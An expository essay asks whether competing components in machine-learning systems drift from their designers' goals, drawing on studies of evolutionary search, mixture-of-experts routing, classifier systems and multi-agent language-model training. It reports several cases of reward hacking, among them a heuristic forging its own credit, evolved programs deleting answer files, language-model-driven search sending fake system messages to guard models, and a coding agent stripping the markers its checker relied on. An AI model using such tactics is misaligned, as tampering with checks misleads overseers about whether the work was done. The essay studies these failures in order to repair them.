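# Do Internal Selection Pressures Drift Away from the Goals That Fund Them?

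## What would it mean for an internal competition to drift from its goal?

Many machine-learning systems contain components that compete with one another. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs and copies the ones that score well. Some large language models contain small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each piece of text. In other systems, whole training runs compete to survive, or several networks contribute to one joint prediction. The designer sets up the competition and spends computing time on it to get something from the system as a whole, such as an accurate forecast or a robot that walks. The competitors respond to something narrower, the procedure that hands out copies, data or influence, and success under that procedure may or may not serve the designer's purpose.

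The *outer objective* is what the designer wants from the whole system, such as low error on new data. A *part* is a unit that competes inside the system. Its *share* is the resource it receives, whether copies, training data, computing time, credit or weight in the output. The *allocation rule* is the procedure that sets each part's share. A part's *contribution* is how much worse the whole would do on the outer objective without it. *Drift* is a shift of shares toward parts, or traits of parts, that do not serve the outer objective better.

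### Four kinds of system

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes evolution as a process that can occur in any physical medium with replication, variation and selection. An evolutionary algorithm does this in software. It copies a data structure that encodes a candidate, randomly changes elements of the copy, and scores the result. The score is the candidate's *fitness*. For a legged robot, it might be the distance a controller carries the robot before it falls, and the controllers that go furthest are copied to produce the next generation. Some digital worlds have no fitness function, and their programs compete for the processor time or memory they need to copy themselves. Researchers use these worlds to study evolution, but the worlds can't drift from a goal because they have no outer objective.

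Population-based training applies the same idea to tuning neural networks' hyperparameters. These are settings that ordinary training does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained between 10 and 80 networks at once, each with its own settings. At intervals (one to ten million steps in their game-playing experiments), the algorithm compares the networks' recent scores. In one version, it replaces the weights and settings of a network in the bottom 20% with those of a random network from the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and training continues. On a suite of 3D game levels, the average final score was 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search that used the same number of runs.

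A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many experts and a *router*, which picks the experts that process each token (a word or part of one). *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) gives the output for an input x as y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is the weight the router gives it. The router keeps the k highest weights and sets the others to zero, so a model can hold thousands of experts but run only a handful per token. The router and experts are trained together on the error of the whole model, using the gradient, the signal used to adjust the model's parameters. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) points out that an expert outside the top k gets no gradient from that token. The router therefore determines which experts learn from a token as well as which ones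 process it.

An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several complete models, usually by averaging them. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks by default. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains independently on the full training set, in its own random order. Other designers train the members together, or weight their predictions unequally afterwards.

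| System | Part | Share | Allocation rule | Outer objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithm | Candidate program or design | Copies in the next generation | Copy the candidates with the highest fitness | A candidate that does the designer's task well |
| Population-based training | Training run, with its weights and settings | Computing time, through copies of the run | At each interval, low scorers copy high scorers | The best possible network at the end of training |
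| Mixture-of-experts model | Expert | Tokens, and the gradient that comes with them | The router picks the top k experts for each token | Low error of the whole model on new text |
| Ensemble | Member model | Influence on the joint prediction | Fixed equal weights, a joint training loss, or a selection procedure run after training | Low error of the combined prediction on new data |

The allocation rules in the table differ widely in how closely they follow their outer objectives. A router learns from the same error as the experts, while a fitness function is whatever the designer wrote down.

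### The test for drift

An internal competition drifts when a part gains share through a change that doesn't improve the outer objective. The competition is working as its designer intended when the whole improves along with the part, or when a part that does badly loses share.

In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) call a healthy system *factored*, meaning that a change to one part alone raises that part's private score if and only if it raises the score of the whole. They also define a part's "wonderful life utility" (after the Frank Capra film), which is close to its contribution. It is the score of the whole system minus what that score would be if everything the part affects were set to a fixed null value.

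A system can be unsafe even when the private scores add up to the score of the whole, as a road example that Wolpert and Tumer take from earlier work shows. Six travellers drive between two towns over two equally good routes, three on each, and every trip has a travel cost of 83 units. Someone then builds a link with a low travel cost between the routes. Each traveller takes the path with the lowest individual cost, the traffic settles with two people on each of three possible paths, and every trip now costs 92 units. The total cost is the sum of the individual costs both before and after the change. If we treat the new link as a part and traffic as its share, the link gets a third of the travellers, but its contribution is negative because closing it would reduce everyone's cost by 9 units.

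Drift in a learning system requires no intention, just as the link's traffic required none. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks foresight and intentionality. It is enough that parts differ, that some of the differences affect share, and that gains carry over from one round to the next. Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 10% more copies per round than its rivals. The ratio of variant to rivals starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so the variant passes half the population in round 49. The outer objective affects this growth only through whatever produced the 10% advantage. If the advantage came from a quirk in how the rule counts, the variant spreads just as fast as one that gained the same advantage by solving the task.

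### Five causes that look alike

A designer looking from outside often sees only that a few parts have grown and the system does worse than it should. At least five processes can cause this, and they need different repairs.

In *rule exploitation*, a part gains share because of how share is computed, without a matching contribution. For example, if a system credits every rule active in the second before a success, a rule that is always active but does nothing gets credit for every success. Removing the part can expose this. If the whole does just as well without a part that had a large share, that share did not reflect the part's contribution.

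Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression*, made this kind of measurement on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a mixture-of-experts language model. They removed experts one at a time and recorded the change in the model's loss, its error at predicting text. Among the 50 experts with the highest router weights, an expert's weight poorly predicted how much removing it would affect the loss, and token counts did no better. Removing some of these experts even lowered the loss. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) points to the reverse case in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On a set of mathematics problems, the router used several experts more than 10% of the time and many others less than 2%, yet pruning experiments suggested that some of the rarely used experts were essential for certain kinds of problem.

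These measurements show that an expert's share of tokens can diverge from its contribution. They do not establish exploitation, because they do not show how the busy experts came to receive their tokens. Removing experts one at a time can also understate their contribution. If two experts are identical, removing either one changes little because the other still does the job, so both look worthless unless they are removed together.

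Removal does little to fix *short-sighted selection*, where the rule measures the right thing too early, so quick gains beat larger later ones. The winner is the best part when the system judges it. For example, one training run might reach 80% accuracy after an hour and stall at 82%, while another is at 70% after an hour but would reach 90% by evening. A system that selects hourly overwrites the second run with the first. A longer evaluation would rank the second run higher.

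The learning rate is the standard real example of this drift. Lowering it improves accuracy immediately, so population-based training lowers it from the start, according to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), although good hand-made schedules keep it high for much of the run. Longer gaps between selections help, but Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* that poor runs then survive longer and that, in the limit, the method becomes random search.

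A result in *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) shows why the test is worth running even when a badly written reward seems the obvious cause. Simulated robots in a hopping task often learned to stand up, which earned the reward for surviving, but never learned to move. Judging agents too early was probably at least part of the cause, because the problem eased when the researchers started with five million steps between selections and gradually shortened the gap to one million. The comparison is not quite clean, since they also raised a threshold that governs when a new generation of agents begins.

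*Self-reinforcing concentration* is a process in which a larger share improves a part, and the improvement brings it a still larger share, whatever started the lead. For example, one of two equally promising experts might receive slightly more tokens in the first batch because of its random starting weights, learn faster as a result, and end up with nine-tenths of the traffic. Shazeer and colleagues observed this loop in their own models. In its extreme form, called router collapse, most tokens go to a few experts and the rest learn little. Testing the leader by removing it is misleading here, because by the end of training it really is the better expert, and removing it does great damage even though its lead began by chance.

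If swapping the starting leader and rerunning the process makes the other expert win, the head start decided the outcome. *Leading the Herd astray* (2008) reports a swap of this kind among people. In an online music market with 12,207 participants, the experimenters inverted the true popularity of songs by unknown bands. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The inversion also reduced the total number of downloads. A designer needs this kind of measurement because a lucky leader is only a problem for the outer objective if the whole system would have done better under a different one.

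Designers often add a rule to prevent concentration, but the *corrective rule may conflict with the task*. The usual example is a load-balancing loss, an extra training penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over experts. In a model with two experts, trained on text that is nine-tenths English and one-tenth Finnish, one expert might specialise in Finnish. The penalty would then push the router to send that expert English until it handled half of all the text, and it would get worse at Finnish. Removing the penalty would reveal the conflict, because the model's error would fall.

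Deleting the penalty can bring the concentration back, so it makes more sense to weaken it in steps. The designer's goals also matter. Li notes that even loads help a model run fast across many devices but do not necessarily indicate useful specialisation. If the designer knowingly accepts a little more error in exchange for speed, then speed is part of the outer objective, and the penalty may be serving that objective.

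The last possibility is that *the whole system exploits the designer's faulty measure*. Suppose a designer wants a program that identifies birds, and scores candidates on photographs in which every owl appears at night. The winning program labels any dark picture an owl. Lehman and colleagues classify evolved programs that exploit a fitness score under "misspecified fitness functions". The internal competition may have worked perfectly in such a case, since the part with the most copies was also the best by the designer's measure. To distinguish a faulty measure from drift in the internal competition, the designer can add photographs of owls in daylight, keep the copying rule the same, and check whether selection now produces programs that recognise owls.

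Several of these causes can operate at once. Doulazmi and colleagues describe a loop in which runs with low learning rates win the early comparisons and replace runs with high ones, leaving fewer and fewer runs able to find something better. The loop begins as short-sighted selection and then reinforces itself. A positive test for one cause therefore does not rule out the others.

### A control without competition

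Some of these systems have a version without the competition. For population-based training, it is random search, in which no run replaces another. For ensembles, it is independent training. If the designer also averages the members equally, each of the M members gets the same data and a weight of 1/M, whatever it does. No change to a member during training can increase its data or weight, so a fault that appears in such an ensemble cannot be drift.

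*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to train an ensemble of M members. Let fⱼ be the prediction of member j, y the correct answer and L the loss. Independent training minimises the average of the members' separate losses, (1/M) Σⱼ L(fⱼ, y). Joint training minimises the loss of their average prediction, L((1/M) Σⱼ fⱼ, y). Under joint training, the best update for one member depends on what the others predict. This allows learner collusion, in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions and so look diverse while their average stays the same. When the architecture and data are the same in both, a fault that appears only under joint training is probably caused by the interaction between members.

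The control covers only training, and competition returns when someone assigns weights to the finished models. *TabRepo* (2023) describes a common procedure for doing this. It starts with the model that has the lowest error, then repeatedly adds whichever model most reduces the error of the running average. The same model can be added more than once, and its weight is the number of times it was added.

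In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built an ensemble from all the models in their benchmark of 51 datasets and found that the models at the top of the leaderboard did not always get the highest weights. They think this is probably because the procedure selects models using validation data, and so favours those that do better on validation data than on test data. If so, weight has shifted toward a trait that does not serve the outer objective. But the procedure also rewards a model for what it adds to those already in the average, and a strong model adds little if it closely resembles another strong model. If this explains the result, the weights may match each model's contribution fairly well, and leaderboard rank is the wrong comparison.

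## Have competing parts been caught taking credit they did not earn?

Showing that a part exploited the rules requires evidence of both how it got its share and how little it contributed. Lenat reported a case with both kinds of evidence in *EURISKO* (1983). EURISKO was a program that searched for new concepts in fields such as set theory, chip design and war games. It stored each concept as a record with named entries. Its *heuristics*, the rules of thumb that guided the search, were stored in the same format, so a heuristic could examine, change or create other heuristics.

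Records had scores between 0 and 1000, which EURISKO adjusted as evidence came in. For example, the record for energy guns, a weapon in a war game, had a Worth score for how useful the gun was on a ship. EURISKO lowered this score from 500 to 100 because simulated ships could buy enough armour to be immune to the gun, and ships that carried it kept losing. Heuristics had Worth scores too. Other things being equal, EURISKO ran the heuristic with the higher Worth, so the score helped determine how much computing time each heuristic got.

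One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly rose to nearly the maximum Worth of 999. Lenat could not see what made it so good, so he began to monitor it. He found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. H59 gained credit by editing the record from which EURISKO computed credit, and it added nothing to the conjectures. Lenat does not measure how many discoveries the program lost as a result.

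Fixing the problem took more than deleting H59, because heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and a later one could have altered any safeguard Lenat wrote. Lenat finally set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This prevents forgery, but it does not check whether properly recorded credit was deserved.

Another faulty heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. It was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to pick it as one of the first to eliminate. Selection removes traits that destroy their own share, so the designer did not have to step in. H59 needed outside repair because its trait raised its share.

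EURISKO's best-known loopholes were in the rules of a naval war game, so they are not examples of competing parts taking unearned credit. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under rules that ran to well over a hundred pages. EURISKO simulated battles between candidate fleets and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Under one rule of the game, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleet of 96 mostly small ships usually met about 20 very large ones. After four exchanges of fire, 46 of its ships faced one enemy ship. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981 and won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

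Lenat saw nothing wrong with these loopholes, because the goal was to win the tournament. Designs gained Worth by winning simulated battles, and the same designs won real matches, so share followed the outer objective. If Lenat had wanted good warships, the problem would have been that the game was a poor model of naval war, and protecting the code that records Worth would not have helped. Lenat also checked the runs about every 12 hours of machine time, threw out heuristics that looked invalid, and credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. We can therefore learn little from the fleet's success about how well Worth scores would have worked unattended.

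### How a classifier system pays its rules

Rules in a *learning classifier system*, a kind of program that John Holland introduced in 1976, can collect credit they did not earn even though, unlike H59, they cannot edit the record of credit. In *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull and Kovacs quote an early description of these systems that lists mechanisms for running rules in parallel, generating new rules and testing existing ones. Each rule has a condition, an action and a strength. In a condition, # matches either 0 or 1, so the rule 1#:0 applies to the inputs 10 and 11 and outputs 0. Strong rules are more likely to act, and a genetic algorithm replaces weak rules with randomly changed copies of strong ones.

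The environment rewards only the final outcome, although earlier rules may have prepared it. Holland's *bucket brigade* passes payment back to them. Bull and Hurst (2002), in *ZCS Redux*, set out the steps for ZCS, a simplified classifier system by Stewart Wilson:

1. An input arrives, and the system finds every rule whose condition matches it.
2. The system picks one of the proposed actions at random, with better odds for actions that have more strength behind them. All the matching rules that propose this action become active.
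3. Each active rule pays a fixed fraction of its strength, typically 20%, into a common bucket.
4. The system shrinks the bucket, typically to 71% of its contents, and splits it equally among the rules that were active one step earlier.
5. If the environment pays a reward, the system takes the same fraction of it, 20%, and splits that equally among the rules active now.
6. Matching rules that proposed a different action lose 10% of their strength as a tax.

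In Holland's version, rules bid for the right to act, and the system explicitly accounts for how specific their conditions are. ZCS drops both features.

Suppose two active rules have strengths of 50 and 30. Each puts a fifth of its strength into a bucket, so they put in 10 and 6. The total of 16 is then reduced to 11.36, and two rules from the previous step receive 5.68 each. If the environment gives a reward of 100, the two active rules share a fifth of it, or 10 each, and end up with strengths of 50 − 10 + 10 = 50 and 30 − 6 + 10 = 34. Over many repeats, both strengths settle at 50, half the reward, because at that strength a rule gives up exactly what it receives.

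The equal split makes free riding possible. If four active rules share a reward of 100, each earns 25. Suppose a fifth rule becomes active and its action interferes, cutting the reward to 90. Each of the five now earns 18. The system has lost 10 and the four useful rules have lost 7 each, but the harmful rule earns 18 instead of nothing, even though its contribution is 90 − 100 = −10. In general, a newcomer that joins n rules and leaves a reward of R′ receives R′/(n + 1), which is positive as long as any reward remains.

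All five have the same strength, so the genetic algorithm cannot distinguish the newcomer from its neighbours and copies it just as often. The newcomer becomes stronger than they are if it is also active in other situations where the rewards are higher. Difference rewards and Eric Baum's artificial economy, which a later section covers, replace the equal split with rewards meant to track contribution.

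### Rules that are right where it pays

Strength is an average over all the situations in which a rule acts, so a rule can earn its strength in one situation and use it to take control in another. Tim Kovacs calls such rules *strong overgenerals*, and Kovacs, Worthy and Spears (2001), in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, describe them as the Achilles' heel of traditional classifier systems. Bull and Hurst give an example with two equally common inputs:

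| Input | Payoff for action 0 | Payoff for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3000 | 1000 |
| 1 | 8 | 1000 |

The best action is 0 for input 0 and 1 for input 1. The rule #:0 outputs 0 for both inputs, so it is wrong half the time. Its average payoff is still (3000 + 8)/2 = 1504, while the specialist 1:1, which is always right, averages 1000. If these are the only two rules that match input 1, with one copy each, the overgeneral rule determines the output about 60% of the time, and the average payoff on that input falls from 1000 to about 404. Removing it would raise the payoff on input 1 without lowering it on input 0, provided the specialist 0:0 was still there.

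This can happen only with certain reward functions. Let a be the reward when the general rule is right, w the reward when it is wrong, and b the reward the correct specialist earns where the general rule is wrong. If the general rule is right in a fraction p of cases, it outscores the specialist when pa + (1 − p)w > b. When every correct action earns the same reward and every wrong one earns less, the general rule cannot outscore the specialist for any p below 1. In the example, where p is one half, a must exceed 1992. If the rule were wrong nine times out of ten, it would need a reward above 9928 each time it was right. Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, calls the uneven rewards this requires a bias in the reward function.

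A designer can avoid the bias in a one-step task by rewarding every correct answer equally, but that option mostly disappears when a task takes several steps. Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues (2000) show in *Strength or Accuracy?* that non-trivial multi-step tasks have biased values even if the final reward is simple. Suppose the reward for reaching a goal is 1000 and each step earlier multiplies the value by 0.71. The correct last move is worth 1000, but the correct move five steps earlier is worth only 180. If a wrong move there wastes two steps, it is worth 91. A rule that is right at the end and wrong five steps earlier averages about 546, three times the value of a rule that makes only the correct early move.

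A bias can produce strong overgenerals, but it does not always do so. Bull and Hurst modelled a population of 400 rules with simple equations. When each rule's fitness was its average payoff, the specialist rule 0:0, which had a payoff of 3000, took over the entire population and left no rule for input 1. When rules that chose the same action had to split its payoff, the population settled into a mix that performed optimally on average.

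Splitting the reward works here because each copy of a rule receives less as the number of copies grows. If 300 copies of 0:0 share 3000 and 100 copies of 1:1 share 1000, every copy receives 10. A single copy of #:0 would receive about 10 on input 0 and 8 on input 1, an average of 9, so it would be outcompeted. Equal splitting therefore removes the overgeneral rule's advantage, even though it also rewards free riders.

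The protection failed when Bull and Hurst raised the payoff for the wrong action on input 1 from 8 to 800. A lone #:0 rule could then receive 800 on that input, and overgeneral rules came to outnumber every kind of correct rule for it. With the full bucket brigade added to the model, overgeneral rules disappeared at the usual learning rate of 0.2, even when 398 of the 400 starting rules were general, but they persisted at a rate of 0.8. The payoffs were the same in both runs, so whether the system drifted depended on how quickly a rule's strength responded to its latest payment.

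In the older scheme, a single number, strength, served as both a rule's payoff prediction and its fitness. Wilson's *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (1995) introduced XCS, in which each rule predicts its payoff and its fitness depends on how accurate that prediction is. The rule #:0 predicts 1504 but receives either 3000 or 8, so it is off by 1496 every time. The specialist 1:1 predicts 1000 and receives 1000, which makes it fitter than #:0. The rule 1:0 is also perfectly accurate, since it predicts 8 and receives 8. XCS can safely keep 1:0 because it chooses actions by predicted payoff and gives more weight to the predictions of fitter rules, so an accurate prediction of 8 counts against action 0.

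XCS needed some tuning before accuracy worked as a measure of fitness. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown (2011), in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, recount that Wilson began with a simple cut-off, which gave the genetic algorithm little guidance for improving rules that failed it. The current formula gives full accuracy to any rule whose error ε is below a threshold ε₀. Above the threshold, accuracy is α(ε/ε₀)^−ν, where α is a constant and ν is usually 5, so doubling the error divides accuracy by 32.

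Kovacs and colleagues also cite a test of UCS, a relative of XCS that learns from labelled examples and uses accuracy raised to the power ν as fitness. On a standard test problem, UCS never improved on its random starting performance with ν at 5, but it reached 100% on the training examples with ν at 10 or more. A rule that is right 90% of the time has 59% of a perfect rule's fitness at ν = 5 and 35% at ν = 10. Both values rank the rules in the same order, so the better rules needed a large enough fitness advantage as well as a higher rank.

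Kovacs then constructed a case that exposes a weakness in XCS, using rewards that are noisier in some states than in others. Suppose one action always yields 500 in a quiet state, but in a noisy state yields 100 or 1100 with equal odds, an average of 600. A specialist rule for the noisy state correctly predicts the average but is off by 500 every time. A general rule for both states predicts 550, and its average error is only 275 because it is off by just 50 in the quiet state. When ν is 5, XCS gives the general rule about 20 times the specialist's fitness. If a second action always yields 575 in the noisy state, the system chooses it over the first, which averages 600, because the general rule predicts only 550 for the first.

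A rule that does badly in some situations can survive on high payoffs from others if its fitness is based on strength, or on low noise from others if its fitness is based on accuracy, as in XCS. XCS is still the better choice for most long tasks, because they are almost certain to have uneven values, while harmful differences in noise depend on the particular task.

### Teams of language models

Some teams of language models are also trained with an equal split of the reward. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that led to a reward more likely. When several models, or several copies of one model, work on a problem together, the simplest approach is to give every member the team's reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) defines free riding in such a team as one member contributing almost nothing and still receiving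 equal credit.

The most detailed evidence comes from a pair of AI agents trained to solve mathematics problems. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines ReMA, an existing method in which a planner sets goals and checks progress while a reasoner does the calculations. Both agents use the same Qwen2.5 model and share one set of weights, but they receive different instructions. Training checks the final answer and applies the same signal to every turn of the dialogue. To measure a turn's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the predictions for the next turn changed.

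Before training, the planner and the reasoner both had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, and its turns were often blank or copied from the planner. The team's accuracy on a set of 500 problems went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after, a difference of three problems. Its average across seven benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a model trained alone reached 55.1%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the team's training reward eventually collapsed to zero.

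Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the signal by the number of turns. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in a correct two-turn dialogue and 1/4 in a correct four-turn one. Training therefore reinforces the habits behind short correct dialogues more strongly, and dialogues with an idle reasoner were shorter early in training. This argument holds only for successes. The same division penalizes short failed dialogues more heavily than long ones, although Zhang and colleagues state the opposite. The net effect should depend on the mix of successes and failures.

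The experiments still suggest that the division matters. Zhang and colleagues built an improved system without it, which averaged 58.4% on the seven benchmarks. Putting the division back lowered the score on one competition set from 62.5% to 55.0% and on another from 52.3% to 47.9%. Removing the division did not fully stop the idleness, so the improved system also gives extra credit to turns that influence what follows. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a misleading turn can also have a lot of influence.

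The idle reasoner did not gain share at the planner's expense. Both received the same credit throughout, and because they share weights, no separate reasoner could grow. The trait that spread was producing short, empty turns. This was rule exploitation to the extent that the division by turns favoured it. The rest looks more like a missing incentive, because an empty turn earned as much as a useful one within any one dialogue.

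An agent gains directly by staying idle when working reduces only its own payoff. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and each player who works loses 0.4. A player who works therefore nets 0.6, while one who stays idle as the other works nets 1. The team's reward is 1 whether one or both work, so idling does no harm in this game as long as the partner keeps working.

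Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of agents in a simple cooking game. The team earned 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, while each agent lost 0.2 for a move and 2 for a collision. Standard training always ended with one agent standing still while the other did the work. When the researchers paired idle agents from different runs, little got done. A method that trained each agent to expect its partner to slack off stopped the idling and raised the reward. In a chasing game, the same method gave slightly lower scores in training but held up better with new partners. These agents were not language models. The researchers did test language models in a debate over school mathematics problems, but they measured accuracy with unfamiliar partners, not free riding.

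A bonus can also create team members that have nothing to do. The survey describes orchestrators, models that assign work to others, which exploit the allocation rule by starting useless helpers to collect a bonus for working in parallel. Free riding can also occur among answers. If a model writes several candidate answers that all share one reward, wrong answers are rewarded when another is right. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) gives wrong candidates nothing and divides the reward among the correct ones using the Shapley value, which averages what each member adds to every possible subgroup. Such calculations take a lot of computation for long dialogues, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes less computationally demanding estimates of what would have happened without a member.

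A team of agents can improve even when every member receives equal credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run organisations made up of a chief executive and up to eight specialists. All the agents used the same weights and received the same training signal, with no estimate of individual contributions. Average scores on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work grew from 40% to 67%, which suggests that they did not generally become idle. A time limit on each task may have helped, because agents could raise the reward by working in parallel before the deadline.

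Those results are compatible with some agents contributing little. With eight specialists available, the trained model beat its single-agent score on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 points over all 16. But a single agent that could write as many tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of that improvement. Zarov and colleagues did not measure what each agent added, and a team's score can improve even if one of its nine members does very little.

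## When evolved programs exploit a fitness score, has selection drifted?

The best-known stories of evolved candidates exploiting a fitness score come from a collection by Lehman and colleagues. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. In many of the stories, candidates were copied because they scored well without doing the designer's task. Unlike EURISKO's H59, which gained its credit through a forged record, most of these candidates did have the property that the score measured.

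Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and wanted them to move over land. Their fitness was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The population evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. Sims then gave each creature time to topple and settle before the measurement began, which removed the advantage of being tall.

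Evolved creatures can exploit a corrected fitness score too. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and at first scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped 7 cm, but some runs produced motionless towers. Krcah then switched to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures scored almost ten times better under this measure without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and as they fell head first, the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

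GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, scored candidate programs on tests. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and a candidate passed by always returning an empty list. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate received a perfect score. The deletion gave that candidate no advantage over its rivals, because the scores no longer separated good programs from bad ones. Better tests and bans on certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs.

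### Search driven by language models

Older evolutionary algorithms change programs at random, whereas in newer ones a language model writes the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The user supplies an *evaluator*, code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. The language model receives some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions. The evaluator scores them, and the best are used in the next round. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of 67 mathematical problems and found a better one on several. For example, it placed 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, two more than the previous record.

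In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply the loop to coding agents, programs that let a language model edit software. Each parent agent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, including weak ones. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. After 80 rounds, the success rate on a set of real software problems had risen from 20% to 50%.

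Both systems also produced exploits. Georgiev and colleagues set up a game in which programs earned 1,000 units for identifying a hidden mathematical function. Programs lost 10 units for each question they put to an "oracle", a cheap language model that had access to the function and instructions not to reveal it. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones used wording that led the oracle to repeat the formula in its reply, and the best programs did this faster. The researchers then limited the oracle to answering "yes" or "no".

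In a logic puzzle from the same work, an unreliable score penalised the right answer. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards misunderstood the questions. Later programs sent the guards fake system messages ordering them to tell the truth and earned the full $110.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an exploit when Zhang and colleagues used it to fix a fault in which a language model writes out an imaginary tool call and its results instead of using the tool. The scorer inserted special markers wherever a real call took place, so a marker in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a call. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications because its code no longer added the markers, which left the scorer with nothing to detect. Another lineage reached 1.67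 by reducing the fault itself. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that exploits were more frequent when it was visible.

Exploits can also distort comparisons between search methods. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 evolutionary runs of 200 rounds each, covering three search methods and five tasks. On a task about scheduling database transactions, the best evolved program appeared to be 5.06 times as good as the best of a set of independently written programs, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When the researchers re-ran the leading programs and counted only those that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02.

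A second exploit, on a task called Cloudcast, passed that kind of completeness check. Cloudcast asks for a cheap way to send data between cloud computing sites, and its simulator calculated the cost from figures that the candidate program supplied. Re-running the program reproduced the false cost, so the researchers had to compare the figures with the real network. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a different exploit on the same task, in which programs tried to call the evaluator themselves and keep the highest-scoring plan. The researchers noticed this by reading the programs. Legitimate programs reached about 0.01 and exploits usually exceeded 0.015, so they discarded everything above 0.015. This cap is crude because it would also discard a legitimate program that scored above it.

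### Which level failed?

In nearly all these cases, the copying rule worked as its designer intended, giving more copies to candidates with higher scores, but the score did not match what the designer wanted. This differs from the strong overgeneral rules in classifier systems, where the rewards were correct but the system averaged them into strength in a way that favoured bad rules.

The distinction between a faulty score and a faulty copying rule matters because they need different fixes. Sims and the GenProg researchers kept selecting for high scores, corrected what the score measured or allowed, and got closer to what they wanted. A better score would not have helped if the copying rule had been at fault. One could still object that the distinction is only verbal, since a fitness score is both the designer's measure and part of the allocation rule. Sims's falling creatures also took over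 a population without serving the outer objective, which is drift by the broad definition.

Data from Oved and colleagues allow a similar comparison across tasks, because the language model and the three search methods stayed the same while the scorers differed in how much they checked.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Serving requests to language models | Answering 2% of the requests | 22 of 120 |
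| Scheduling transactions | Scheduling 3 of 300 | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles in a square | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The scorers of the last two tasks check that the output is valid. The comparison fits the view that exploits depend on gaps in the scorer, but it is not a controlled experiment because the tasks differ in other ways too.

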